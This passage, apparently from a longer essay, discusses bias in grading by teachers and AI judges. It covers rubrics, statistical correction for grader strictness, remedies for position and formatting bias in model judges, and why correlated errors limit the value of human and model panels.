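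Nobody seems to have tested whether a rubric would do the same for political bias, and the effect may well be smaller. A boy's race has nothing to do with whether he recounted his weekend "with some detail", but a rubric for a political essay might ask whether the writer answers the main objection, and graders who support the essay's conclusion may have a different objection in mind from those who oppose it. The rubric would probably help most with items that both can check in the same way, such as whether the essay cites a source for each statistic.

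Quinn's experiment also shows a limit of anonymous marking. A school could remove the boy's name from the page, but his brother's name would still suggest his race. The writer's position in a political essay is even harder to hide, because it is part of what the grader has to assess.

### Correcting for strict and generous graders

Schools can also correct the marks afterwards. One statistical method starts from the idea that each grader turns the quality of an essay into a mark in their own way:

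mark = a + b × quality + error

Here a is how generous the grader is, and b is how much the grader rewards better work. They correspond to the constant and q in the earlier rating equation. The correction has four steps:

1. All the graders mark a few of the same essays, and divide the rest among themselves.
2. The school compares their marks on the shared essays. Suppose Ann gives two of them 60 and 80, and Ben gives them 50 and 60. A difference of 20 points for Ann is only 10 for Ben, so Ben's mark is 20 plus half of Ann's.
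3. The school uses this relationship to convert the other marks. If Ben gives an essay 58, Ann would have given it (58 − 20) ÷ 0.5, or 76.
4. With more graders and some random error, a statistical model estimates everyone's a and b together, along with the uncertainty in each.

In a simulation with real exam marks from a university politics course with three graders, a single shared exam usually halved the average error in students' rankings. The improvement was this large mainly because one grader was consistently stricter than the other two.

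This doesn't correct myside bias, because the equation has no term for agreement. A grader who adds 0.6 points to essays she agrees with and subtracts 0.6 from the others is neither strict nor generous on average, so the model doesn't change her marks. But if all the shared essays argued against her view, she would look 0.6 points too strict. The correction would then add 0.6 to every mark she gave, raising the error on essays she agrees with from 0.6 to 1.2 points.

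A school could add a term for agreement, but it would need to know each grader's opinions and have graders mark many more essays in common. Suppose the random error in a mark has a standard deviation of one point, and the school already knows what mark each shared essay deserves. For the school to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an own-side gap of 0.65 points, a grader would have to mark about 75 shared essays, split evenly between the two sides. That is a lot of extra work for a teacher but very little for an AI judge, so this kind of correction may be more practical for AI. Getting people from both sides to agree on what marks the shared essays deserve would be the hard part.

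### Remedies for a single AI judge

Since Germani and Spitale found that naming a Chinese author lowered models' agreement with a statement, an obvious precaution is to hide the source. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, list other cues that can mislead an AI judge, such as a confident tone, an impressive-sounding citation, or a note that 90 percent of people prefer one of the answers. They add a cue to a pair of answers without changing which answer is better, and count only pairs that the judge got right without the cue, so that they don't mistake ignorance for bias. They found significant biases in the judges they tested, though the pattern varied between judges.

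Telling a model to ignore a cue is less reliable. In the experiment on writing style, both models marked down informal answers despite such an instruction. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that all nine models tended to prefer the answer labelled A, despite a prompt meant to prevent this.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested several other remedies on five models. In the order swap, the model gives a verdict twice, with the two answers in opposite orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. With the rubric, the model scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. A third remedy requires the model to reason step by step before giving its verdict, and a fourth combines all three. The table shows how much each remedy changed the models' agreement with human verdicts, in percentage points, from the model it helped least to the model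 it helped most.

| Remedy | 400 ordinary pairs of answers | 200 pairs with a tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Order swap | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| Rubric | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.2 to +7.3 | 0 to +13.0 |
| All three | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

The order swap did harm in the second set because every pair had a clearly better answer, so a tie was always wrong. A school can avoid this by averaging the scores from the two orders, or by sending conflicting verdicts to a person. It shouldn't skip the swap, though. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that reversing the order changed 32 percent of their smallest model's verdicts and 12 to 15 percent of those from a stronger family of models.

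The rubric alone did little in Soumik's test, which measured agreement with people. Quinn measured a gap between two groups, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A remedy could raise a model's agreement with people by making it share their bias.

Soumik measured the bias toward formatting more directly, by giving the models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with features such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five models strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time, while two human readers chose it 57 percent of the time on average. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference in some models but didn't remove it. Converting every essay to plain text before marking is simple and should work better.

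Zhou and colleagues tried a more ambitious remedy, training judges on examples in which the worse answer contained the misleading cue. The judges became less biased and kept most of their general ability. Bias based on political position isn't one of the 12 biases they studied, and it would be harder to train away because changing an essay's position usually changes its arguments too. Pairs of arguments with reordered sentences, like those Deans-Browne and Singmann used, might be suitable for this training.

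### Panels of people and panels of models

A panel can be less biased than its members if their biases point in different directions. Carro and colleagues tested panels on the same debates about little-known science that they gave to single judges. Some people discussed a debate in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, for up to ten minutes. Others discussed it with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. The researchers also used individual answers they had already collected to calculate what groups of people would have decided by voting. In weighted voting, more confident people's answers counted for more.

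The AI panels had three or seven members. In some panels, the members were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In others, they came from five different models and had demographic personas. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, voting | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| People, weighted voting | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |
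| People, discussing | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| People, each with two AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Three copies of one model, voting | 50.5 | 53.8 | – |
| Three copies of one model, weighted voting | 52.5 | 55.3 | – |
| Seven copies of one model, discussing | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| Seven mixed models, discussing | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

Weighted voting gave people the highest accuracy, but most of the improvement came from reading the debate. After reading it, the people whose answers went into the votes were individually right about 61 percent of the time, so weighted voting added only about 4 points. Judging from the percentages, there were 72 groups, too few to distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

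Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in this experiment. Of the people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate, 74 percent were right. On a question such as abortion, though, the most confident judges may just be the most committed partisans, so giving their votes more weight could increase the panel's bias.

The panels of identical models did not gain significantly from voting or discussion, but the experiment's design made a gain unlikely. Each judge's prompt gave it a general belief that was either true or false. Judges with the true belief outnumbered the others by one in half the panels and were outnumbered by one in the rest. If every judge had voted in line with its assigned belief, the vote would have been right half the time, which is close to what happened. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well AI models vote when nobody assigns them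 beliefs.

Discussion among identical models mostly produced conformity. In panels of three, 25 percent of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8 percent of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54 percent of minority judges gave in, and accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. When the panel didn't have to agree, minority judges with the true belief had been more confident than those with the false one, but they gave in more often.

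Discussion significantly helped only the mixed panels of seven. In these panels, 28 percent of minority judges with the false belief switched to the right answer, while 11 percent of those with the true belief abandoned it. Carro and colleagues can't say whether the different models or the different personas were responsible, and they didn't test voting in mixed panels.

### Why correlated errors defeat a vote

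The usual argument for voting assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of nine judges is wrong in 20 debates out of 100. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of five or more will be wrong in only about 2 of the 100.

Now suppose all nine judges share a misconception that misleads them in the same 12 debates, and each makes 8 other mistakes independently. The majority will be wrong in those 12 debates and almost never in the rest. Adding more judges with the same misconception can't bring the number of wrong verdicts below 12.

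A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges, and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent votes if r is 0, but to only one if r is 1.

Kohli applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

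The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved. But we can't rely on the best judge alone for contested questions, because nobody can identify it without knowing the right answers.

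Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be worth about twice as many votes as the models. But an answer counted as right if most of the people chose it, so their errors may have looked less alike than they would against an outside standard.

Asking the same model repeatedly is even less useful. Yang and colleagues tested juries of repeated verdicts from one model. For a small Qwen model, a single verdict was right 46.3 percent of the time, a majority of three 47.5 percent, and a majority of five 48.2 percent. Errors in the Qwen models' repeated verdicts were correlated at 0.94 or higher.

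Newer models also tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model judged 91 to 93 percent of the pairs correctly, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between different versions of Google's Gemini.

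Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong, good judges would all be marked wrong on those pairs. Among judges this accurate, that alone could produce a correlation above 0.4.

Adding weaker models to a panel makes its votes more independent but doesn't always make the panel more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. The larger panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, the larger panel did better than those three.

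Correlated errors also affect tests for bias. If a researcher asks ten models to judge 100 pairs of essays, the 1,000 verdicts are not independent evidence. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, the result was statistically significant when they treated every verdict as independent, but not when they counted each pair only once.

None of these studies used political arguments, but a shared political lean would have a similar effect. If every model in a panel adds 0.4 points to the left-wing side's score, the panel's average is also 0.4 points higher. Most models lean left in their own answers, so the models in a panel could all agree because they share that lean.

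### Simulated discussions among biased judges

Voting works best when judges have diverse opinions and form them independently. Mercier and Claidière point out that discussion tends to reduce diversity and independence, although in small groups it can make individual answers more accurate.

Baccini and colleagues simulated discussions among people with myside bias. Smaller groups were more likely to reach the truth than larger ones, the opposite of what happens when independent judges vote. This may be because an early argument can create a slight opinion, which affects how the group weighs everything it hears later.

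*An Agent-Based Model of MySide Bias in Scientific Debates* (Dupuis de Tarlé, Michelini and colleagues, 2024) studies a bias in producing arguments instead. Its simulated scientists choose between two theories, each with the same number of supporting arguments. They attack these arguments and defend them by attacking the attacks. Each scientist prefers the theory with more undefeated arguments. Biased scientists mostly look for attacks that help their own theory. Biased groups reached the truth less often than unbiased groups.

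A shared standard for rejecting weak arguments and an even initial split between the two theories both reduced the harm. These resemble a rubric and a balanced panel, so the model gives some reason to combine them. But the model simulates scientists, who produce arguments as well as judge them, and no experiment with real graders or debate judges seems to have tested the combination.

### Setting up a fair comparison

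A fair comparison of human and AI judges would use equal numbers of each. Otherwise, six people might beat one model only because averaging reduces random error. Six copies of the same model are worth little more than one vote, so the AI panel should include models from different developers.

All the judges should read the same anonymous texts in plain formatting and use the same rubric, with the same examples of how to apply it. They should record their scores before any discussion.

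The researchers would also need to know the judges' prior beliefs. A panel of three can't be evenly split, so four or six people would be better, with half from each side. Averaging their scores avoids most ties. The researchers should publish the results for supporters and opponents separately, so that a school whose graders are mostly on one side can estimate its graders' bias. An evenly split AI panel may be hard to assemble, because models from different developers often share opinions. Researchers could give some models personas, but would first have to check that the personas change how the models score arguments.

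Few schools would pay six people to mark every essay. A school where one teacher normally marks each essay should also compare the AI with single teachers who use the rubric. It could have the balanced panel mark only a sample of essays, use the panel's average scores to estimate the AI's lean, and subtract that lean from the AI's marks on the rest. This would work only if the lean is about the same from topic to topic, so the sample would have to cover many topics.
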